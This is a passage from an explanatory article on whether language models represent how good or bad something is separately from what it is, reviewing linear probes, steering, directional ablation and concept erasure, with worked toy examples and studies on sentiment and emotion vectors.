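# Do trained networks encode how good or bad something is separately from what it is?

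## What does it mean for a network to hold a judgment apart from a concept?

A language model that processes the words "ice cream" may represent the ice cream as cold, a descriptive property that is part of what ice cream is, and also as good, which is an evaluative property. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain evaluative representations, which encode how favourable an object is to the model in its current context. A network could hold enough information about an object or act to name, define or categorise it (its concept identity), and also information about how good or bad it is (the evaluative component). The question is whether researchers can read and change the evaluation while the concept identity stays the same.

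It is not obvious that networks can hold judgments apart from concepts. Wasps, cancer and murder appear mostly in negative contexts in the text that models learn from, so a network might not need a separate record of badness. It could store "wasp" and work out "bad" only when a question requires it. "Good" can also mean pleasant, morally right, harmless or preferred. Researchers often call the scale from positive or pleasant to negative or unpleasant "valence", but a moral verdict need not fall on that scale. A model might also encode the descriptive fact that people like ice cream without having any evaluation of ice cream that affects its own choices.

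Whether a network encodes the harmfulness of a request separately from its topic matters for monitoring. Google DeepMind runs small classifiers on the internal activity of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the best of these perform about as well as a separate language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost to run. The hard cases are requests from people defending their own systems, because they cover nearly the same topics as requests from attackers. A classifier that detects only the topic will flag both groups, so a useful one has to detect whether the request is harmful.

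Developers would also like to change what a model endorses or helps with without changing what it knows. That is feasible if the network encodes "harmful" separately from its information about what poisons and weapons are. If the two are encoded together, changing the judgment risks damaging the knowledge. The question also has philosophical interest because, as Gilg and colleagues note, some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. The researchers do not test whether language models have such experiences or conclude that they do.

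### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how each layer computes something from the list of numbers at a token and adds the result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's starting list plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Different layers can write into different parts of the stream without disturbing one another, so there is at least room for an evaluation to be stored separately from a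 concept.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes for an input at a given layer and token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation in the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Attention in each layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence. For example, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replaced LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the last word and closing punctuation of a false statement with those from a true one, and the model became more likely to label the false statement true.

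### Directions and projections

A single entry in the residual stream has no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector v in activation space. The position of an activation h along v is given by the dot product h·v, which is found by multiplying the corresponding entries of h and v and adding up the products. If v has length one, h·v is the projection of h onto v.

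Suppose a network's activations had only two numbers, and its activation for ice cream was h = (4, 3). If coldness lay along c = (1, 0) and goodness along g = (0, 1), the projection h·c would give a coldness of 4, and h·g would give a goodness of 3. The two directions would be orthogonal, meaning at right angles, with a dot product of zero. Moving ice cream's activation any distance along g would therefore leave its coldness at 4.

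The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts correspond to directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces it to earlier work on word vectors and lists sentiment among the simpler attributes it covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features correspond roughly to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. It adds that these directions are rarely perfectly orthogonal, partly because of superposition, in which a network packs many features into overlapping parts of the space. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes that even when a concept is linearly present, the direction researchers recover from a limited set of examples may be contaminated by whatever else tended to occur alongside it. This is a serious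 worry when looking for a goodness direction, because if all the good items in a data set are desserts and all the bad ones are insects, a direction that separates them is as much a dessert direction as a goodness direction.

### Reading a property: probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that takes activations as its input. The researcher records the activations for a few hundred labelled items, say safe and unsafe requests, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score

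w·h + b

comes out high for one class and low for the other. The usual fitting method for two classes is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. For a graded label, such as how strongly people like something, ordinary regression does the same job. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the score. The researcher then tests the probe on items that played no part in the fitting, and if it does better than chance there, the property is decodable from that layer.

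To say that a probe can decode a judgment from a network is a modest claim, since the probe may be picking up the wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with XSTest, a set of prompts that puts the same alarming words into safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). The measure was AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on four models beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20. On a second collection of prompts, the margin fell as low as 0.03 for one of the models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded harmful but were benign, so they were responding partly to how harmful a request sounded.

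A second way to get a direction needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the good items, averages those of the bad items, and subtracts:

d = μ(good) − μ(bad).

Dividing d, the difference of means, by its length gives a unit vector v. On clean data, v can point in almost the same direction as the one a probe finds. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed a sentiment direction both ways in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal.

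But logistic regression and the difference of means can also find different directions, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose goodness and sweetness lie along overlapping directions, and sweetness varies just as much among the good items as among the bad. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from goodness to cancel out sweetness, which sorts the items better but represents goodness less accurately. The difference of means ignores the spread within each class, so in this case it still points along goodness. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on true and false statements, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's output.

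Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means, Σ records how activations spread within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ tilts the direction heavily away from d, and a very large λ gives back d. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best one for changing the output, which lay closer to the difference of means. This pattern held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the probe's direction is the right one to edit.

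### Changing a property: steering and directional ablation

A more fundamental limit of probes is that they can detect information the network never uses. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, gives this as its reason for going beyond probes to interventions. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

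Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations as it continued a new text. After the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult and the steered model produced a declaration of love.

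A shift like that is evidence that the direction affects evaluative output, but steering may have changed other things too. In the ice cream example, where the activation is (4, 3), suppose goodness lies along g = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one but overlaps with coldness. Steering with α = −5 then takes the activation to (1, −1). The ice cream is now bad, as intended, but its coldness has also dropped from 4 to 1. Strong pushes can also derail a model in ways unrelated to the target, so careful studies compare directions at strengths that disturb the rest of the model's behavior equally. For instance, Sadeghi and Becker fixed how far steering could alter the model's predictions on neutral sentences, and scaled each push to the length of the activation it modified. Without such scaling, strengths are barely comparable across models, because activations can differ greatly in size. The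 average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in their Llama model and in the thousands in their Gemma model.

Turner and colleagues tested whether steering damaged a model's general knowledge, using a benchmark of nearly 30,000 sentences, and found that it did not. This is reassuring, but a model could keep its general knowledge and still lose knowledge of the particular thing whose evaluation was changed.

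Directional ablation removes a direction instead of pushing along it. For a v of length one,

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The term h·v measures how much of v the activation contains. Subtracting that much of v makes the projection onto v exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. An earlier form of the method appears in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (2016), which identified a gender direction in word vectors and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour suffers without a direction, whereas steering tests whether adding more of it changes the output.

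Researchers often ablate a probe's direction and infer from the drop in performance whether the model needed the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is risky. Jiang ablated a probe's direction in small networks that tracked bracket depth or the parity of a bit string, and a fresh probe trained on what was left recovered the original accuracy. This can happen when a network writes a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first entry. Ablation turns h into (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry without loss. When Jiang removed directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy on the task, compared with under 3% when the same number of random directions was removed.

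These were not evaluative tasks, and the directions came from fitted classifiers. A difference of means, d, should work better on a two-way contrast like good against bad. In the tiny case it points equally along both entries, so ablating it removes the contrast from both. EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post by an open research group, cites a general theorem that neutralising the difference of means is necessary and sufficient to erase what any linear probe could read about a binary concept. The post also proves that d has a positive dot product with the weights of every linear predictor that beats a constant guess. Moving an activation along d therefore shifts the output of all such predictors in the right direction, including one the model itself may be using, even if the researcher's labels only loosely match the model's own concept. These results cover only linear information. A network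 could still hold the evaluation in some non-linear form, or retrieve it again from a token that nobody ablated.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests but declines some.

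Post-training changes some directions more than others. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness is much the same before and after post-training, while the direction for refusal differs and transfers poorly from the base model. Harmfulness looks more like truthfulness. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on base models and applied them, unchanged, to later models built from them, some instruction-tuned and others trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet on XSTest the AUC never fell by more than 0.011. A good–bad direction that appears in a base model must have come from predicting text, whereas one that appears only after post-training may be a by-product of learning which requests to refuse.

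## What would show that the two are linearly separable?

The claim that evaluation and concept identity are linearly separable could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that evaluation is decodable. A stronger claim is that evaluation can be read along a single direction, even for concepts not used to find that direction. A still stronger claim is that an activation is the sum of a concept part and an evaluation part. The strongest is that the two are causally separable, so that changing one inside the network does not affect behaviour that depends on the other.

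### Four claims and the tests they need

A probe's accuracy on held-out items tests decodability, but it means little without a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, requires comparing the probe with the same probe trained on random labels and with the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences in the text. A probe's failure is less informative than its success because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a network may hold information in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

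A probe fitted on foods could pass that test on other foods and fail on animals. To show that a single direction reads evaluation in general, a researcher has to find it using some kinds of thing and test it on others. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran such a test on 46 image networks in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They took the direction from clean to dirty in pictures of one kind of thing, such as kitchens, and compared it with the change from clean to dirty in pictures of another, such as carpets. They used differences between random pairs of pictures as the baseline. The match beat the baseline in 99.5% of cases within one kind of thing, but in only 51.8% across kinds. A network can therefore have a clean–dirty direction that works for kitchens and a different one for carpets.

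Neuroscientists run the same check on brains and call it cross-condition generalisation. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, researchers could decode the current task rule from one monkey's neurons, but a decoder fitted on some conditions performed at chance on the others.

The additive claim is about the activations themselves. Write h(c, e) for the activation when the network processes concept c with evaluation e. The claim is that

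h(c, e) = m + a_c + b_e,

with little left over, where m is the average activation, a_c is the shift that the concept produces and b_e is the shift that the evaluation produces. Testing this takes a grid, in which each concept appears with each evaluation. For example, suppose that along one direction cake scores 5 in good contexts and 1 in bad ones, and wasp scores 1 and −1. The average is 1.5. Cake sits 1.5 above it and wasp 1.5 below, and good and bad contexts also sit 1.5 above and below. The sum predicts 4.5 for cake in a good context, so the remaining 0.5 is an interaction, something that belongs to the combination and to neither part. Here interactions make up 1/19 of the variance, or about 5%, and the additive claim holds up well.

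Such a split, which statisticians call a functional ANOVA, is always exact, so the informative result is how much falls into the interaction terms. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies it to language-model activations with three variables at once. Some apparent interaction may just be variation between texts. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to a text encoder's vectors for reviews and found it only partly adequate, but a substantial part of the misfit seemed to come from differences between reviews with the same labels. Averaging over many wordings in each cell of the grid reduces this problem. Sonthalia and colleagues also define a weaker condition, in which the shift from bad to good has the same direction for every concept but may differ in length.

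To show causal separability, a researcher must change the evaluation inside the network and check that the model's evaluative answers change while its naming, defining and classifying do not. Both checks are needed, because an edit that does nothing also leaves recognition intact. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that might have passed the second check alone. The direction tracked whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, and it generalised beyond the prompts used to build it, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

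Additive effects do not establish causal separability, because two edits can have additive effects even when each also changes concepts it was not meant to change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences labelled for sentiment, subject area, tense and voice. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features, and steered the feature that correlated best with each concept. Steering two features together had almost exactly the summed effect of steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98. But steering a single feature also moved the other concepts, as measured by probes on the final layer. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the autoencoder.

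*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses "causally separable" in another technical sense, for concepts that can each vary freely without the other changing, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female). Two concepts can be causally separable in this sense even if a given edit to a network changes both.

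### The fixed-value trap

Most data sets used to look for valence give each word one rating, which creates a problem for the decodability test that even perfect accuracy would not fix.

Imagine a network with three concepts, each with an entry of its own: wasp is (1, 0, 0), holiday is (0, 1, 0) and bread is (0, 0, 1). Vectors like these, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are one-hot. People rate the three at −1, 1 and 0.5. Now take a probe with weights

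w = (−1, 1, 0.5).

The probe's score w·h is −1 for wasp, 1 for holiday and 0.5 for bread, which matches the researcher's labels exactly. But the network contains no record of value. These numbers are the probe's weights, which came from the labels.

The problem extends beyond one-hot vectors. If each concept c has a linear readout r_c that gives 1 for that concept and 0 for all the others, then multiplying each readout by its concept's valence and adding the results gives a linear readout of valence. So valence is linearly readable whenever concept identity is linearly readable and every concept has a fixed valence. The same is true of any other fixed number assigned to each concept, such as the number of letters in its name or a number chosen at random.

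Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes can learn arbitrary labels. Their main task was to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language network. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Since it could learn random labels almost as well as parts of speech, its high score on the real task is little evidence about what ELMo encodes. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

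A lookup table fails on words it does not contain. In the toy network, if a fourth concept had its own new entry, no training example would have influenced the probe's weight for that entry. If that weight started at zero, the probe would give the concept a score of 0 however good or bad it was. Tests on new concepts are therefore much more informative than tests on new sentences about old ones.

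They are not conclusive, though. Real concepts share descriptive features, so a probe trained on "wasp" as a bad example will probably classify "hornet" correctly because hornets resemble wasps. Holding out whole categories helps, but a few descriptive properties, such as being dangerous, go with badness in almost every category, and a probe might be adding those up. The additive test avoids this ambiguity because it requires the same concept to take different values. With only one value per concept, a_c and b_e always appear together, so we can't tell which produced the shift.

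### The dimension trap

A probe has one weight for each of the d dimensions, plus an offset. That makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Asking it to give n items their n chosen scores sets up n equations,

w·h_i + b = y_i,

and if n is no more than d + 1, these have a solution for any choice of scores, as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Three such points in a plane can fall into two groups in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight. With four points at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

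Language models have far more dimensions than most word lists have words. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied 360 words that people had rated on 32 scales. The smaller of their two main models, Llama 3.2 3B, has 3,072 dimensions. If the word vectors are in general position, a hyperplane in that space can separate the words under any of the 2³⁶⁰ possible good/bad labelings, including meaningless ones. So if a probe fitted to all 360 words sorts them without error, that is no evidence that the model encodes how good or bad they are.

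Kozlowski and Boutyline avoided this problem by not fitting a probe to the 360 words. They built each scale's direction from ten separate pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible, and then checked where the 360 words fell along it. Testing a fitted probe on held-out words also guards against the problem, because a probe that has used spare dimensions to match random labels will drop to chance on new words. But each of the 360 words had one average rating per scale, so a design like this still cannot distinguish an evaluation from descriptive features that accompany it.

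### Overlap and the choice of coordinates

A direction can pass the held-out tests and still be a poor one to edit. Suppose "cake" has the activation h = (1, 0, 0), and the network recognises cake by reading the first entry. Suppose also that the best direction for goodness is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. The projection h·v is 0.6. Ablating v removes 0.6v = (0.36, 0, 0.48) from the activation, which leaves

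h′ = (0.64, 0, −0.48).

The goodness score is now zero, as intended, but the cake readout has fallen from 1 to 0.64. In general, when an activation points along a concept's readout and the readout has cosine similarity ρ with the ablated direction, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the concept's score remains. The loss is 1% at ρ = 0.1 and 36% at ρ = 0.6.

Whether the loss matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the readout. A model that names the highest-scoring concept would still answer "cake" at 0.64 if every other concept scored near zero, but it might not if "pie" scored 0.7. Overlap is therefore a sign of possible damage, and only testing the model's behaviour can show whether any occurred.

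A small overlap is also weaker evidence of separation than it seems. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the directions for goodness and some concept may be nearly at right angles only because the space is large.

Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates. At the end of a transformer, the model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that word. Park and colleagues point out that applying any invertible matrix to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the activations leaves every dot product the same. The model's predictions don't change, so training gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other, even though the angles between directions can differ.

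If the third entry in the cake example is stretched tenfold and everything that reads the activation compensates, the network computes the same function as before. But the goodness direction becomes (0.6, 0, 8), and its cosine similarity with the cake readout falls from 0.6 to about 0.07. Ablating the goodness direction by the same method now leaves the cake readout at 0.994, a reduction of less than 1% instead of 36%.

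Steering's effect on a readout does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that probe weights and steering vectors transform in opposite ways when the coordinates change. The dot product of a readout's weights with a steering vector is therefore the same in both coordinate systems. Here it is 0.6, so adding v once raises the cake readout by 0.6 with or without the stretch. The dot product is a better measure than the angle of how much an evaluative push disturbs a concept.

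How freely vectors can be changed without affecting the model's output depends on where in the network one looks. Yao and colleagues show that standard attention allows any invertible change to the vectors that determine which tokens to copy from (queries and keys), so the angles between them are not a property of the model. This freedom does not extend to the residual stream, so it does not rule out meaningful angles there. Park and colleagues suggest choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. They estimate it from the spread of word vectors across the whole vocabulary. If they tuned it to the concepts under test instead, finding those concepts orthogonal would not be evidence that the network encodes them separately.

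### Correlated attributes and the damage from removing them

In ordinary text, good things differ from bad things in many other ways, and a probe trained on goodness may rely on those differences. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use a correlated attribute even when the network keeps that attribute and the target attribute in separate entries, and the target's entry alone gives 100% accuracy.

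This happens because, when several boundaries separate the data perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Suppose each activation is (sweetness, goodness), and the hardest examples are a good item at (1, 1) and a bad one at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only goodness has a margin of 1, while one pointing along (1, 1) has a margin of √2, about 1.41, so training tends towards the second. A few unsweet good things elsewhere in the data will not prevent this if they are far enough from the boundary.

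If we ablate that tilted direction to try to remove goodness, the item at (1, 1) moves to (0, 0) and loses its sweetness too. A sweet but bad item at (1, −1) does not change, so its badness is still fully readable. A good item of neutral sweetness, at (0, 1), moves to (−0.5, 0.5), which makes it half as good and somewhat unsweet. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of such removal mixes the two attributes or damages the wrong one, and that later rounds cannot undo this. Enough rounds can reduce the whole activation to zero.

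They then tested the method on classifiers that they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so removing it correctly should not have affected performance. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, but was maintained when they were not. These results show that ablating many directions can remove more than the intended concept, so a drop in performance afterwards is weak evidence that the model was using that concept. Ablating a single direction can also leave some of the concept behind, as Jiang's refitted probes showed.

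Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for detecting a contaminated probe. It uses the minority group, the examples that break the correlation (here, sweet bad things and unsweet good ones). The researcher compares the probe's accuracy on that group with the accuracy of a clean probe, trained on data in which sweetness never varies:

ψ = |1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the clean probe|.

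If the two accuracies are 60% and 90%, ψ is 0.33. A probe that relies only on goodness scores close to zero.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a concept without relying on a trained probe. It is based on the theorem cited in EleutherAI's post, that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess once every class has the same average activation. LEACE changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit that makes these averages equal using a linear map plus a constant.

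For a two-way concept such as good against bad, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − d · [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference of means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations spread. The edit moves each activation only along d, but it decides how far to move it by reading a different direction, Σ⁻¹d, which discounts the dimensions where activations vary widely anyway. Directional ablation uses the same direction for both jobs. According to *MidSteer* (2026), ablation coincides with LEACE when the activations have an average of zero and spread equally and independently in every dimension. LEACE also does not depend on the choice of coordinates in the way ablation does, since the same edit is the smallest under every inner product.

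In one test, *LEACE* erased gender from the vectors that BERT, a language network from 2018, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Ideally, erasing an evaluation while keeping the concept would give roughly the same result.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erasure against non-linear classifiers. It distinguishes erasing an attribute overall from erasing it within each group. Suppose good desserts sit one unit above bad desserts along some direction, and good insects sit one unit below bad insects. With equal numbers of all four, good and bad items have the same overall average, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a probe restricted to desserts could easily tell good from bad.

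The edit also removes whatever else d has picked up from the data set, so the guarantee does not mean that only the evaluation disappears. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines a variant called SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label that the researcher wants to protect. A researcher who has labels for concept identity could use SPLINCE to protect it in an evaluative experiment.

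### Designs that escape the traps

The most direct way to avoid the fixed-value trap is to give the same item different values in different contexts. A knife can appear in a kitchen or in an attack, and a character in a story can love or hate the same meal. A probe that has memorised a value for each concept will give both versions the same score. However, a probe can also succeed by detecting the valence of context words such as "love" and "hate", so the researcher should balance the wording or use contexts whose words are neutral on their own.

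The converse design gives different items the same value. If people rate a sunrise, a pay rise and a cured illness equally highly, an evaluative direction should score all three about the same. A direction that also encodes sweetness or danger will give them different scores. Data sets should also contain many cases that break the usual correlations, because Kumar and colleagues' score can detect a contaminated probe in these cases.

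Testing on held-out concepts guards against both memorised values and spare dimensions, and it works best when the researcher holds out whole categories. A score well below chance can also be informative, because it can show that a direction carried over with its sign reversed. This happened in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, where a decoder trained to tell left from right using a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 on that of the prey the person ignored. An evaluative direction could also reverse between, say, a hero's gains and a villain's.

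A text-encoder baseline trains the same probe on vectors from a separate network built to represent what texts mean. This shows how well the meaning of the text alone predicts the evaluation. The probe's results suggest that the model under study adds an evaluation of its own only if the probe does better on that model's vectors than on the encoder's.

The basic control for an intervention is to remove or add a random direction, or set of directions, in the same way. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69, so editing alone did not cause the harm. Erasing part of speech with an older, cruder method raised the error to 3.24, which would have made part of speech look much more important than it is. Random directions are a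 weak control because in a large space they barely affect anything the network uses. A stricter control is a direction for an unrelated property, such as tense, that accounts for as much of the variation in the activations as the evaluative direction does.

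## Can "good or bad" be read from a single direction?

Much of the later work on valence in language models builds on Tigges and colleagues' study of sentiment. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". Then they recorded a model's activations at the adjectives and looked for a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones.

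### One sentiment direction, found five ways

They fitted the direction by five methods. Logistic regression and the difference of means use the labels "positive" and "negative". K-means and principal component analysis (PCA) ignore the labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters by distance, and the direction runs from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until changing an activation's position along it has the largest possible effect on whether the model continues with a positive or a negative word.

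In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.03 with a random direction. K-means and PCA found nearly the same direction without labels, probably because sentiment was the largest difference among these activations. This is to be expected, since adjectives in a fixed movie-review template differ in little else. In a harder test on ordinary web text, the researchers took the tokens with the most extreme 0.1% of readings at either end of each direction and asked GPT-4 to classify them as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4's answers agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the method used to find the direction.

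The reading for a word also changes with its context. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2 small and turns positive after a few layers. The reading flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 examples of negated words, again depending on the method. The sample is small, but a probe that had memorised one value per word could not produce this result.

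To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped one number between two inputs. If h is the activation for a positive phrase, h* is the activation for a negative one, and v has length one, the swap is

h′ = h + (h*·v − h·v)v.

This swap gives the positive phrase the negative phrase's position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review sentences in which people rated every phrase. They kept only phrases that Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, classified correctly, and matched them into 460 pairs of equal length. Swapping along the DAS direction at a single layer flipped the model's classification 53.5% of the time.

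Only DAS came close to that figure. On the Treebank, the directions from the other four methods flipped 12% to 17% of verdicts, and a random direction flipped 0.6%. On the template, with new adjectives, the same four methods flipped 73% to 86%. Overfitting to the template can't explain DAS's lead, since the Treebank is different data. But DAS searches for whatever changes the output, and the researchers warn that it may do so by pushing activations into states that never occur naturally. The safer conclusion is that the ordinary sentiment direction has a modest effect on verdicts about real reviews.

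Ablation had a larger effect. The researchers tested Pythia-2.8b on reviews that it had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

### Sentiment stored on commas and names

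Ablating the same direction only at the commas lowered performance by 18 points, nearly half of the total drop. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been using commas to store the sentiment of the words before them.

Tigges and colleagues studied this more closely with short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous", and the researchers measured how strongly it preferred the right word. They then replaced the model's internal values at the phrase about John hating parties and at the comma after it with values from a story in which John loves parties. This reduced the preference by 75%. Replacing the values only at the phrase reduced it by 38%, and only at the comma by 37%. The model then copied the information forward to the second mention of "John" and to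 the word "feels", where later layers read it.

The model relied more on punctuation as distance grew. With no extra text after "John loves parties.", the full stop had 0.29 times as much influence as the phrase itself. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text, it had 1.15 times as much.

This is some of the most relevant evidence in the study, because the comma is the same token in every story but its reading still varies. An evaluation can therefore be encoded at a token other than the word that expressed it. However, the experiments tracked only sentiment, and the comma may also encode that the sentiment was about parties.

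Describing sentiment as a single direction with positive and negative ends is partly a choice. The researchers also found a direction x for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction y to x gives a direction p for positive sentiment, and subtracting y from x gives a direction n for negative sentiment. One could equally start with p and n as separate directions and recover y as (p − n)/2. The researchers also leave open whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component that several task-specific directions share.

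### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers at Anthropic applied a similar approach to a much larger model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories about a character feeling each emotion for each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m_e is the average for emotion e and m is the average over all the emotions, the emotion vector is

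v_e = m_e − m.

Every emotion appears with the same 100 topics, so the effect of a topic such as a family dinner largely cancels out when "joyful" is compared with "terrified". If the good things were all desserts and the bad things all insects, it would be much harder to tell whether a direction separated good from bad or desserts from insects.

The emotion vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To correct for this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and used PCA to find the directions p_1, p_2, and so on that accounted for half of the variation in its activations. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector, using the same subtraction as in directional ablation.

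The first principal component of the 171 cleaned vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounted for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions along this component correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81. The second component accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or activated an emotion is.

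No human ratings were used to find the first component, so the result can't come from a probe memorising labels or exploiting spare dimensions. But emotions make it hard to test whether evaluation is separate from concept identity, because being unpleasant is part of what misery is. A network that represented only the meaning of "miserable" would still place it near the bad end. Concepts such as wasps or tax returns avoid this problem because unpleasantness isn't part of their meaning. The component also leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, as one would expect if the network distinguishes anger from grief.

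### The painkiller test

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to meaning and not just wording by writing prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The readings along the emotion vectors changed with the dose.

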